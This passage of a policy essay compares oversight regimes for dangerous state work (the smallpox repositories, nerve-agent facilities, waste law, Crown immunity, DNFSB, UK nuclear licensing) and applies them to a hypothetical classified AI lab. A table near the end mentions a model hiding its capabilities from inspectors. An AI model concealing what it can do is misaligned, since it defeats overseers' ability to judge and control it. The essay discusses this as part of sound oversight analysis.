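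Other people want a state-led project in one country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence and must do so before China. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to do this. A single secure site might be harder to steal from than several company offices, and merging the companies' efforts would end the race between them, though not the race between countries. By the reasoning of 1946, it would make that race worse, because a national monopoly gives every rival government a reason to start its own project.

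### Smallpox

Control of the smallpox virus is the closest thing to a working global monopoly. In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories held the virus. It had escaped from one in London in 1973 and killed two people, five years before the fatal escape in Birmingham. WHO then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since 1984 only two authorised collections have existed, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia, now at the VECTOR laboratory in Siberia.

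Nobody has reported an escape from either collection. That is the best evidence for a licensed monopoly, though more changed than the number of sites. Once the disease was gone, hospitals no longer needed laboratories to test for it, so laboratories did much less work with live virus. Containment also improved.

WHO sends independent experts to inspect both sites every two years. They visited VECTOR in November 2025, while Russia was at war with Ukraine, and the CDC the following spring. These visits partly answer the consultants' worry about inspectors who don't do the work, because somebody who knows how to contain Ebola can judge a smallpox laboratory without having handled smallpox. But the experts usually come when the laboratory is shut for maintenance, so they can enter areas that are normally closed but don't see staff handling live virus. The experts also have little power. After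 a 2017 visit, WHO (2017) asked the CDC for a plan to fix the problems within 30 days and stated that safety remained the CDC's responsibility.

The known mishaps at the two sites have been minor or have involved hazards other than smallpox. A CDC freezer holding smallpox failed in April 2021. Staff moved the samples to another freezer, told WHO and moved them back in August, according to a CDC document reposted as *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*. At VECTOR, a scientist died of Ebola in 2004 after pricking herself with a contaminated needle. A gas explosion there injured a worker in 2019, and Russian officials said the damaged room held no pathogens.

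A worse failure may have gone unnoticed for years. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons official, said the Soviet Union kept tons of smallpox for use in weapons and had VECTOR develop better ways to make it. If he was right, one of the two governments trusted with the virus was preparing to attack people with it, and the official arrangement gave its scientists a respectable reason to have it.

The monopoly has other gaps. The six vials that turned up in Maryland in 2014 had been outside it for decades. In 2017 scientists in Canada, working with an American company, announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. A determined laboratory might now be able to make smallpox without stealing it. The exemption was also supposed to be temporary. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that member states have agreed repeatedly since the 1990s that the last samples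 should be destroyed, but keep putting off the date while research continues.

### Nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but armies need real nerve agents to test gas masks and antidotes. The treaty therefore lets each member state give a "single small-scale facility" a small monopoly on making the most dangerous chemicals. Britain's is at Porton Down and America's is at Edgewood, Maryland. A country may never have more than one tonne of these chemicals. No reaction vessel at the facility may hold more than 100 litres, and international inspectors visit regularly.

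There are exceptions. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, approved laboratories may make similar amounts for medicine and research, and research laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year don't have to declare what they make.

These size limits are a good idea that the 1946 plan lacked. They allow enough for defence but not for a war, so inspectors can measure tanks and count kilograms instead of asking about motives. The limits don't help with undeclared facilities. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, a few months after inspectors had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russia, which denies it. An assassin needs only a few grams, and a small laboratory is much easier to hide than a uranium mine.

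### What Bostrom did and didn't recommend

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general case for this sort of control in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point draw a black ball, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless humanity has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, no world authority can reliably stop governments, and people's motives vary enough that somebody would want to cause the damage. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than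 half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, only very strong preventive policing and global governance would give general protection. He does not claim that it is true. His extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to software that checks for signs of danger. He calls the possibility of a black ball a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He discusses some of these considerations, including the danger of tyranny, and does not conclude that the measures are justified overall.

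Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, replied in a 2022 essay that such an authority would probably increase the danger. To prevent disasters for centuries, it would have to stay in power, so it would want weapons that nobody else had and AI powerful enough to watch everyone. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebellion. Tabarrok concluded that the authority would search the urn for black balls while stopping everyone else from developing defences against them. He also argued that having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to solve it, as with the wasteful farm subsidies that most governments could abolish but don't.

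Several readers objected in the comments that Tabarrok had presented Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and he conceded that some of his wording had been sloppy. One pointed out that a defence might be invented but not be in place everywhere in time, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The same reader thought strict controls might be needed only for certain activities and only during a dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this works only if someone can reliably take the powers back afterwards. Another reader noted that strong global rules for one technology don't require a world government.

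The readers were right about Bostrom, but Tabarrok's main point still holds. The authority planned in 1946 would eventually have been the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, and by Alibek's account the Soviet Union did with smallpox what Tabarrok predicts. How far his argument applies depends on what the monopoly controls. He had in mind a state that watches everybody, and he accepted that narrower policing of nuclear weapons had done some good. A body that stores smallpox doesn't need to crush dissent, but a laboratory with the world's only superintelligent AI would be much more like the state he feared.

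### Exceptions for nobody

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares that fear. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction from AI at 8 or 9 percent. But he warned that putting all the power into one organisation would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He also objects to AI rules that exempt national security bodies, as the EU's AI Act does for military systems, citing the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Its origin remains unknown, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk certainly came from a military plant. Such an exemption applies the strictest rules to companies but not to the organisations with the strongest reasons to build weapons.

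In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted to allow AI trained only on biology, but said he would drop that exception if it complicated the ban. He also wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

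Yudkowsky's reason is that he believes nobody knows how to control an AI much cleverer than people, and that even the most careful laboratory in the world would therefore get everyone killed. His argument depends little on whether governments are careless or power-hungry. If he is right, giving one body an exemption is pointless unless it can be trusted to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would stop if it couldn't prove its models safe, so much of their disagreement with him is about whether a laboratory founded to build advanced AI would stop. His own plan still raises the problem of power, because somebody has to be strong enough to enforce it.

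### One site or many

If ten laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident every year, the chance that at least one has an accident in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. Closing nine of them cuts this to 0.1 percent, but only if the last one does no more work than before. If it takes on all the other nine's work, and accidents rise in proportion, the risk returns to about 1 percent. A monopoly therefore reduces accidents mainly by doing less of the dangerous work or by doing it more carefully. The number of sites matters more for theft, because a thief who can choose among ten laboratories will pick the least secure.

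A single failure may also do more harm. If an accident at the only site were ten times as bad, the expected loss would be the same even at 0.1 percent. A smallpox outbreak would now do more harm because eradication has left most people without immunity. Experts worry that the United States could not produce enough tests, vaccines and treatments to contain one, according to CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*. If one laboratory lost control of the only advanced AI model, nobody else would have a comparable system to help stop it.

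A monopoly also has no rivals to notice its mistakes, but outsiders can notice them without running a competing programme. A private company discovered that the army's anthrax was alive, a Swedish power station detected the fallout from Chernobyl, and Hugging Face spotted OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. These outsiders needed only instruments, a sample or their own records. A treaty could allow one body to do the work and let many others measure the results.

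A monopoly is therefore easiest to justify when the work requires something scarce and easy to detect, the world needs very little of that work, and outsiders can inspect it without doing it themselves. Smallpox research nearly met all three conditions until scientists learned to build viruses from ordered DNA. Frontier AI needs scarce chips, but governments and companies want as much of it as they can get, and it is unclear whether outsiders could judge a secret laboratory's models. If nobody can do the work safely, Yudkowsky is right that there should be no exemption. Buterin and Tabarrok are right wherever the exempt body could use what it makes to keep its licence. The CDC can't use smallpox to defy Congress, but the sole owner of a superintelligent AI might be able to ignore the treaty that granted its monopoly.

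## Which arrangements have made governments obey safety rules?

Most dangerous government work will never move to a single trusted body, so governments need ways to make ordinary agencies obey safety rules. Legislatures have tried removing an agency's immunity, sending in outside inspectors, and giving an independent board a say in funding. Agencies usually resisted. Hardly anyone measured the results, and the best figures are on hazardous waste.

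### Letting regulators fine the government

The hazardous-waste law of 1976 applied to federal sites, but for years regulators could do little when those sites broke it. The Congressional Research Service (1990) described EPA as "largely confined to jawboning". States were also limited, because Congress had made agencies subject to the law's "requirements" and most courts held that a state's fine was not a requirement. In 1990 a task force of state attorneys general and governors asked Congress to waive federal immunity explicitly, which the Justice, Defense and Energy departments opposed. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at a uranium plant.

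Less than six months later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. It let EPA and the states fine federal agencies, even for a single violation, and let state inspectors into federal sites. It also added federal agencies to the law's definition of a "person", the word that almost certainly excludes them from California's and New York's AI laws. A fine paid to a state leaves the federal government instead of moving between federal accounts, and the state must generally spend it on environmental work.

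Agencies kept some protection. Prosecutors can charge an agency's staff under waste law, but not the agency itself. The Energy Department also got three years of immunity from fines for storing waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because it had no way to treat much of it. After that, it stays immune only while it follows a treatment plan that a state or EPA has approved and ordered it to carry out. This exemption is better than most because the department loses it if it doesn't act.

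In 1993, 44 percent of the federal sites that inspectors visited had no violations of the most serious class. That share rose to 88 percent by 1998 and later settled at about 90 percent, according to *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage*, a page on FedCenter, a government website for agencies' environmental staff. The law probably caused some of the improvement, but EPA began measuring only after it passed, so nobody knows whether compliance was already improving. Inspectors may also visit different sites each year, and the weapons plants were producing much less after the Cold War. The page gives no figures for private sites over the same years.

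### Nineteen deaths at Stanley Royd

In August 1984, a salmonella outbreak at Stanley Royd, a large psychiatric hospital in Wakefield, northern England, made 355 patients and 106 staff ill and caused or contributed to 19 deaths. The health secretary, Norman Fowler, told Parliament in January 1986 that the infection had probably arrived in contaminated chickens and multiplied in roast beef that the kitchen had not properly refrigerated (Hansard, 1986).

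The hospital belonged to the Crown, so food-hygiene law did not apply to it. An inquiry declined to blame Crown immunity, because the environmental health officers who gave evidence said they would not have prosecuted over this kitchen even if they could have. An MP had told the Commons that one officer would have prosecuted but for the immunity (Hansard, 1985). The inquiry heard its witnesses directly, whereas the MP was reporting at second hand, so immunity was probably not decisive. It may still have contributed to the neglect. The hospital had suffered salmonella outbreaks in 1974 and 1979, and managers had been postponing work on the kitchen since 1978 although the money was available.

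The case for reform relied more on evidence from other hospitals. Michael Meacher, an opposition MP, cited a survey by environmental health officers in which 60 percent of hospital kitchens broke the hygiene rules. Officers would have prosecuted 97 hospitals if the law had let them.

About two weeks after Fowler's statement, the government decided to end hospital catering's immunity from food law. For years it had told health authorities to act as if that law applied to them, but it now accepted that patients needed stronger protection (Hansard, 1986). Parliament then extended the reform to workplace-safety law (Hansard, 1986). A minister had refused that March to lift the immunity for hospital laboratories (Hansard, 1986), but the wider law covered all premises that a health authority used.

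The change took effect in February 1987. Authorities also had to discuss inspectors' reports in public every year. By July, some had altered their spending priorities and building plans, junior minister Edwina Currie told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). This is modest evidence that the threat of prosecution prompted action that guidance had not. Currie saw no need to study the effects, so it is unclear whether fewer patients got food poisoning.

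### A reprimand instead of a fine

British government departments have kept their immunity from prosecution under workplace-safety law, although its duties bind them. HSE, which enforces the law, instead uses a procedure called Crown censure when it has enough evidence that it would expect a court to convict any other employer. HSE summons the department to a hearing and, if it confirms the censure, publishes a lasting record of the failure, but the department pays nothing. Individual civil servants can still be prosecuted, as HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees* explains.

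HSE's register lists 46 censures between May 1999 and October 2024, 26 of them against the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Another went to a government veterinary agency. For more than two years, its laboratory in Devon sent colleagues samples that might have contained live bovine tuberculosis bacteria. The staff who received the samples believed the bacteria were dead, and managers failed to act when employees raised concerns. Dugway and the CDC made much the same mistake with anthrax.

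HSE has even censured its own laboratory. In October 2016 a steel vessel there burst while staff were filling it with hydrogen, and the burning gas injured a worker's hands, face and neck. HSE deserves credit for putting the accident on the same public list as everybody else's, but an outside body should have judged it.

Censure is much milder than prosecution. In 2017 a tank gun exploded on a range in Wales and killed two soldiers. HSE authorised a censure of the ministry and a criminal charge against the defence contractor responsible for the tank's safety case, the written argument that it is safe to use. Neither decision is a finding of guilt, but only the contractor could be fined. Local councils have no Crown immunity. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that Hampshire County Council paid £1.4 million in 2019 after a small child suffered life-changing injuries. A Crown body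 received a censure after a child fell through a glass floor at a castle it ran.

Censures can also be very slow. Private Conor McPherson was shot dead during a badly planned night exercise in August 2016, but HSE didn't censure the army until May 2024. It had already censured the army in 2015 over another soldier's death in a live-firing exercise. Such training is dangerous under any rules, so a second death doesn't prove that censure is useless. But a reprimand that comes nearly eight years after a death will have little influence on how anyone plans the next exercise.

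### A safety board with one member

The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, amid growing alarm about the Energy Department's weapons plants. The board's engineers examine the plants, and its members can send the energy secretary formal recommendations. The secretary doesn't have to follow them but must respond publicly. The board can't fine the department or stop its work. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law as describing the secretary's role as "operator and regulator", so the department still regulates itself.

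The board's advice can still achieve a lot when the department acts on it. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos, New Mexico, could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department strengthened the building and reduced the amount of plutonium that could burn.

The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in early 2025, and Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Congress had made the problem worse in 2019 by barring most members from staying on after their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). After a year without a quorum, the board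 can offer only informal advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. It has therefore lost its only way to force the secretary to answer publicly. It still had a single member in August 2026, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), on the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news.

The department has also restricted what the board can see. In the summer of 2026, the board's chair wrote to Congress that officials had denied the board unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) links these refusals to the government's push to make more nuclear weapons. The association campaigns for disarmament, but the vacancies and the chair's letter don't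 depend on its interpretation.

The safety board's staff continue to find problems. In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glove box at the Los Alamos plutonium building, the fourth preventable one since 2023. Most of the glove boxes there lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. Rocky Flats had its first big glove-box fire decades earlier, in 1957. At the department's underground waste store, also in New Mexico, the board's staff recorded two near misses in August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). The staff can only report that fire suppression is missing, whereas an inspector with the power to stop work could keep unprotected glove boxes out of use until it was installed.

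### The trial that ended in 1999

The Energy Department once planned to stop regulating its own nuclear safety. In 1995 an advisory committee appointed by the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, recommended external regulation of nearly all of it. The following year she announced a plan to transfer the work to the NRC over about ten years. The two agencies tested the arrangement at three sites, including the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California.

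The NRC concluded that it could regulate such sites without great difficulty or expense. The department drew the opposite conclusion from the same trials, and a later secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan in 1999 because he thought the benefits would not justify the cost. Some of the department's concerns were reasonable, since many buildings predated modern standards and it was unclear whether the department or its contractors should hold the licences. The safety board also opposed putting the weapons plants under the NRC, though it stood to lose most of its work if that happened.

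The trials were a poor test of the main question. They mostly covered fairly low-hazard facilities, where an outside regulator costs little and has few problems to find, and they were too short to show any effect on accidents. They didn't show how much regulation by the NRC would have cost at a plutonium plant, or what it would have prevented there. More than 25 years later, the department could still rewrite the rules for its new reactor programme without telling the public.

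### Britain licenses its bomb factory

Britain extended nuclear licensing to government sites, a step the Energy Department decided against. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale, lost its exemption from licensing in 1990. The weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London, came under licence in 1997, after the government had hired a private company to run them. A licensed site must satisfy the civilian nuclear inspectorate, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which can stop work there.

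In May 1998 a digger at Dounreay, the authority's site on the north coast of Scotland, cut the power supply to the area where staff processed nuclear fuel. Because the site was licensed, inspectors were able to keep the plants there shut, which the American board could not have done. The inspectors also audited the whole site. They made 143 recommendations and found that the authority had handed so much work to contractors that it had too few skilled staff of its own. The site had held a licence for eight years by then, so licensing had not prevented this decline.

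At Aldermaston, the ministry had handed the work to a company that had no Crown immunity. The company paid a £1 million fine in 2018 after an electrical accident nearly injured a worker. The ministry took the company back into public ownership in 2021, and the licence stayed in force.

This is good evidence that civilian inspectors can regulate nuclear weapons work without giving away its secrets. Britain had an easier job, with two main weapons sites instead of a network of plants across a continent. Its system also has gaps. The reactors in its submarines need no licence, and where the Crown is the employer, inspectors' notices to stop work "are not legally binding", according to ONR.

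### A board that could refuse the money

Biologists and politicians have proposed stronger oversight for laboratories too. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Rand Paul and the Democrat Gary Peters, would create a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its members would be five scientists from outside government, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director who is also a scientist. None could have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

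Under the bill, an agency could fund high-risk research on dangerous pathogens only if a majority of the board approved. The board would have 120 days to decide and could set the minimum level of containment. It would have much more power than the review body set up in July 2026, which only makes recommendations. The bill also covers research in the government's own laboratories, and would let the board demand classified records and review classified projects. Officials who knowingly failed to check whether a project was high-risk would permanently lose their security clearances.

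The bill also deals with vacancies, perhaps by accident. When a president appoints nobody to the nuclear safety board, the weapons plants keep operating with less scrutiny, whereas agencies could not lawfully fund the riskiest experiments if Paul's board had no members. The danger is that a president hostile to science could block useful research by leaving Paul's board empty.

The board's powers would come from its control of federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could ignore it. It would also be easy to overload, because agencies would have to notify it before funding any life-sciences research, including tens of thousands of harmless projects a year, and it could hire at most 25 staff besides its director. Its main task would be to approve projects before they start, so it might never discover that a laboratory's drains leak.

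Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long called for an independent biosafety agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The health and agriculture departments now inspect laboratories that hold select agents, and each leads inspections of the other's laboratories. The new agency could take over this work. If Congress also gave it authority over private laboratories, it would cover those that rules tied to federal grants do not.

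Many scientists worry that more regulation would mean more checklists, which can miss the real danger. Select agent inspectors counted vials and matched names while Dugway was mailing live anthrax around the country. Rules can also drive scientists away from useful work. In 2001 Iowa State University destroyed its historic collection of anthrax strains to avoid having to guard it. Beatrice Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the security laws of 2001 and 2002 had made research on select agents two to five times as expensive, judging by the number of papers published per million dollars. That probably overstates the effect, since funding rose suddenly after the anthrax letters and papers take years to appear. But the laws did make research more expensive, including research on vaccines.

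A better inspector asks the laboratory to prove that its methods work. British nuclear regulation works roughly this way. The operator has to write a safety case and defend it. Inspectors need more skill to assess a safety case than to use a checklist, and the case can be wrong, but writing it makes the operator think about its own hazards instead of filling in a standard form.

### Rules for secret programmes

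The same reforms would suit secret government work with AI or pathogens. Secret programmes should have the same safety duties as companies, and inspectors with security clearances should check that they comply. EPA inspected Groom Lake this way. HSE inspects British military sites under a standing agreement, sometimes sending one inspector for half a day and sometimes a team for several days, according to *MOD-HSE General Agreement Annex A* (2014).

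The inspector should work for a body that neither runs nor funds the programme, such as HSE at Pirbright, and should be able to stop the work, as at Dounreay. If the regulator's top posts are empty, new high-risk work should wait. To prevent a president from blocking the work by leaving those posts empty, the law could let a senior career official decide whether it can start after a fixed time.

Some exemptions will still be necessary. The government should disclose each one, including the duty it removes and the date it ends, as presidents must under the hazardous-waste law. Presidents kept renewing the Groom Lake exemption, so each renewal should also require a condition to be met, such as a new inspection.

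Operators should report accidents to the outside regulator within days, because they may not know that a mistake matters elsewhere. The operators at Chernobyl needed to know about the effect of the graphite tips, which Soviet engineers had discovered in Lithuania. People who are harmed should receive compensation without having to prove fault, since the proof may be secret. Congress eventually did this for the victims of nuclear testing. Taking the payments from the programme's budget would also give its managers a reason to prevent the harm.

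### What this would mean for a classified AI laboratory

Suppose a defence department's secret laboratory, which has a budget of $500 million a year, trains a frontier model to break into enemy computers. The laboratory plans to test the model with the safeguards off, on a network that staff believe is not connected to the internet. All the costs in this example are invented.

| Reform | Yearly cost | What it might catch | What it would miss |
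|---|---|---|---|
| Same duties, checked by five cleared inspectors | $2 million | An internet connection that the staff thought was closed | A model that hides what it can do |
| Separate regulator that can stop work | $1 million, plus delays | A restart before anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier failure | A danger that no expert has recognised |
| Published notice of any exemption | Almost nothing | An exemption that the legislature never knew about | Any technical fault |
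| Expiry after a year | $0.5 million | Precautions designed for last year's weaker model | Faults that appear between renewals |
| Incident reports to the regulator | $0.5 million | A mistake that another laboratory is about to repeat | An accident that nobody notices |
| Compensation without proof of fault | $0.5 million | Nothing directly, but managers have more reason to be careful | Harm that nobody traces to the laboratory |

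The last cost assumes a 1 percent chance each year of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers the model attacks. The reforms cost $4.5 million in total, or 0.9 percent of the budget. Without the compensation they cost $4 million, so they pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a $400 million accident by one percentage point.

Three of the failures in the table happened in 2026: the open connection at Irregular, the early restart at OpenAI and the outdated precautions at AISI. An inspector could find an open connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from the test network.

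Delay could cost far more than the inspectors. If the regulator took two weeks to approve each of three big tests a year, and the whole laboratory stood idle while it waited, the lost time would be worth about $58 million. The actual loss would be smaller because most of the staff would have other work to do, but the regulator would still need a deadline and enough people to meet it. Security vetting can take over a year, so the regulator would have to recruit inspectors well before the laboratory needed them. In a real emergency, the defence secretary could go ahead without approval by signing a 30-day waiver, which would go to the regulator at once.

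These reforms would do little to stop an authorised employee from copying the model's weights, much as Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the atomic bomb. But the laboratory already has a strong reason to prevent theft, because it would lose its advantage over the enemy, whereas it has much less reason to protect outsiders, such as a hospital it doesn't know about.
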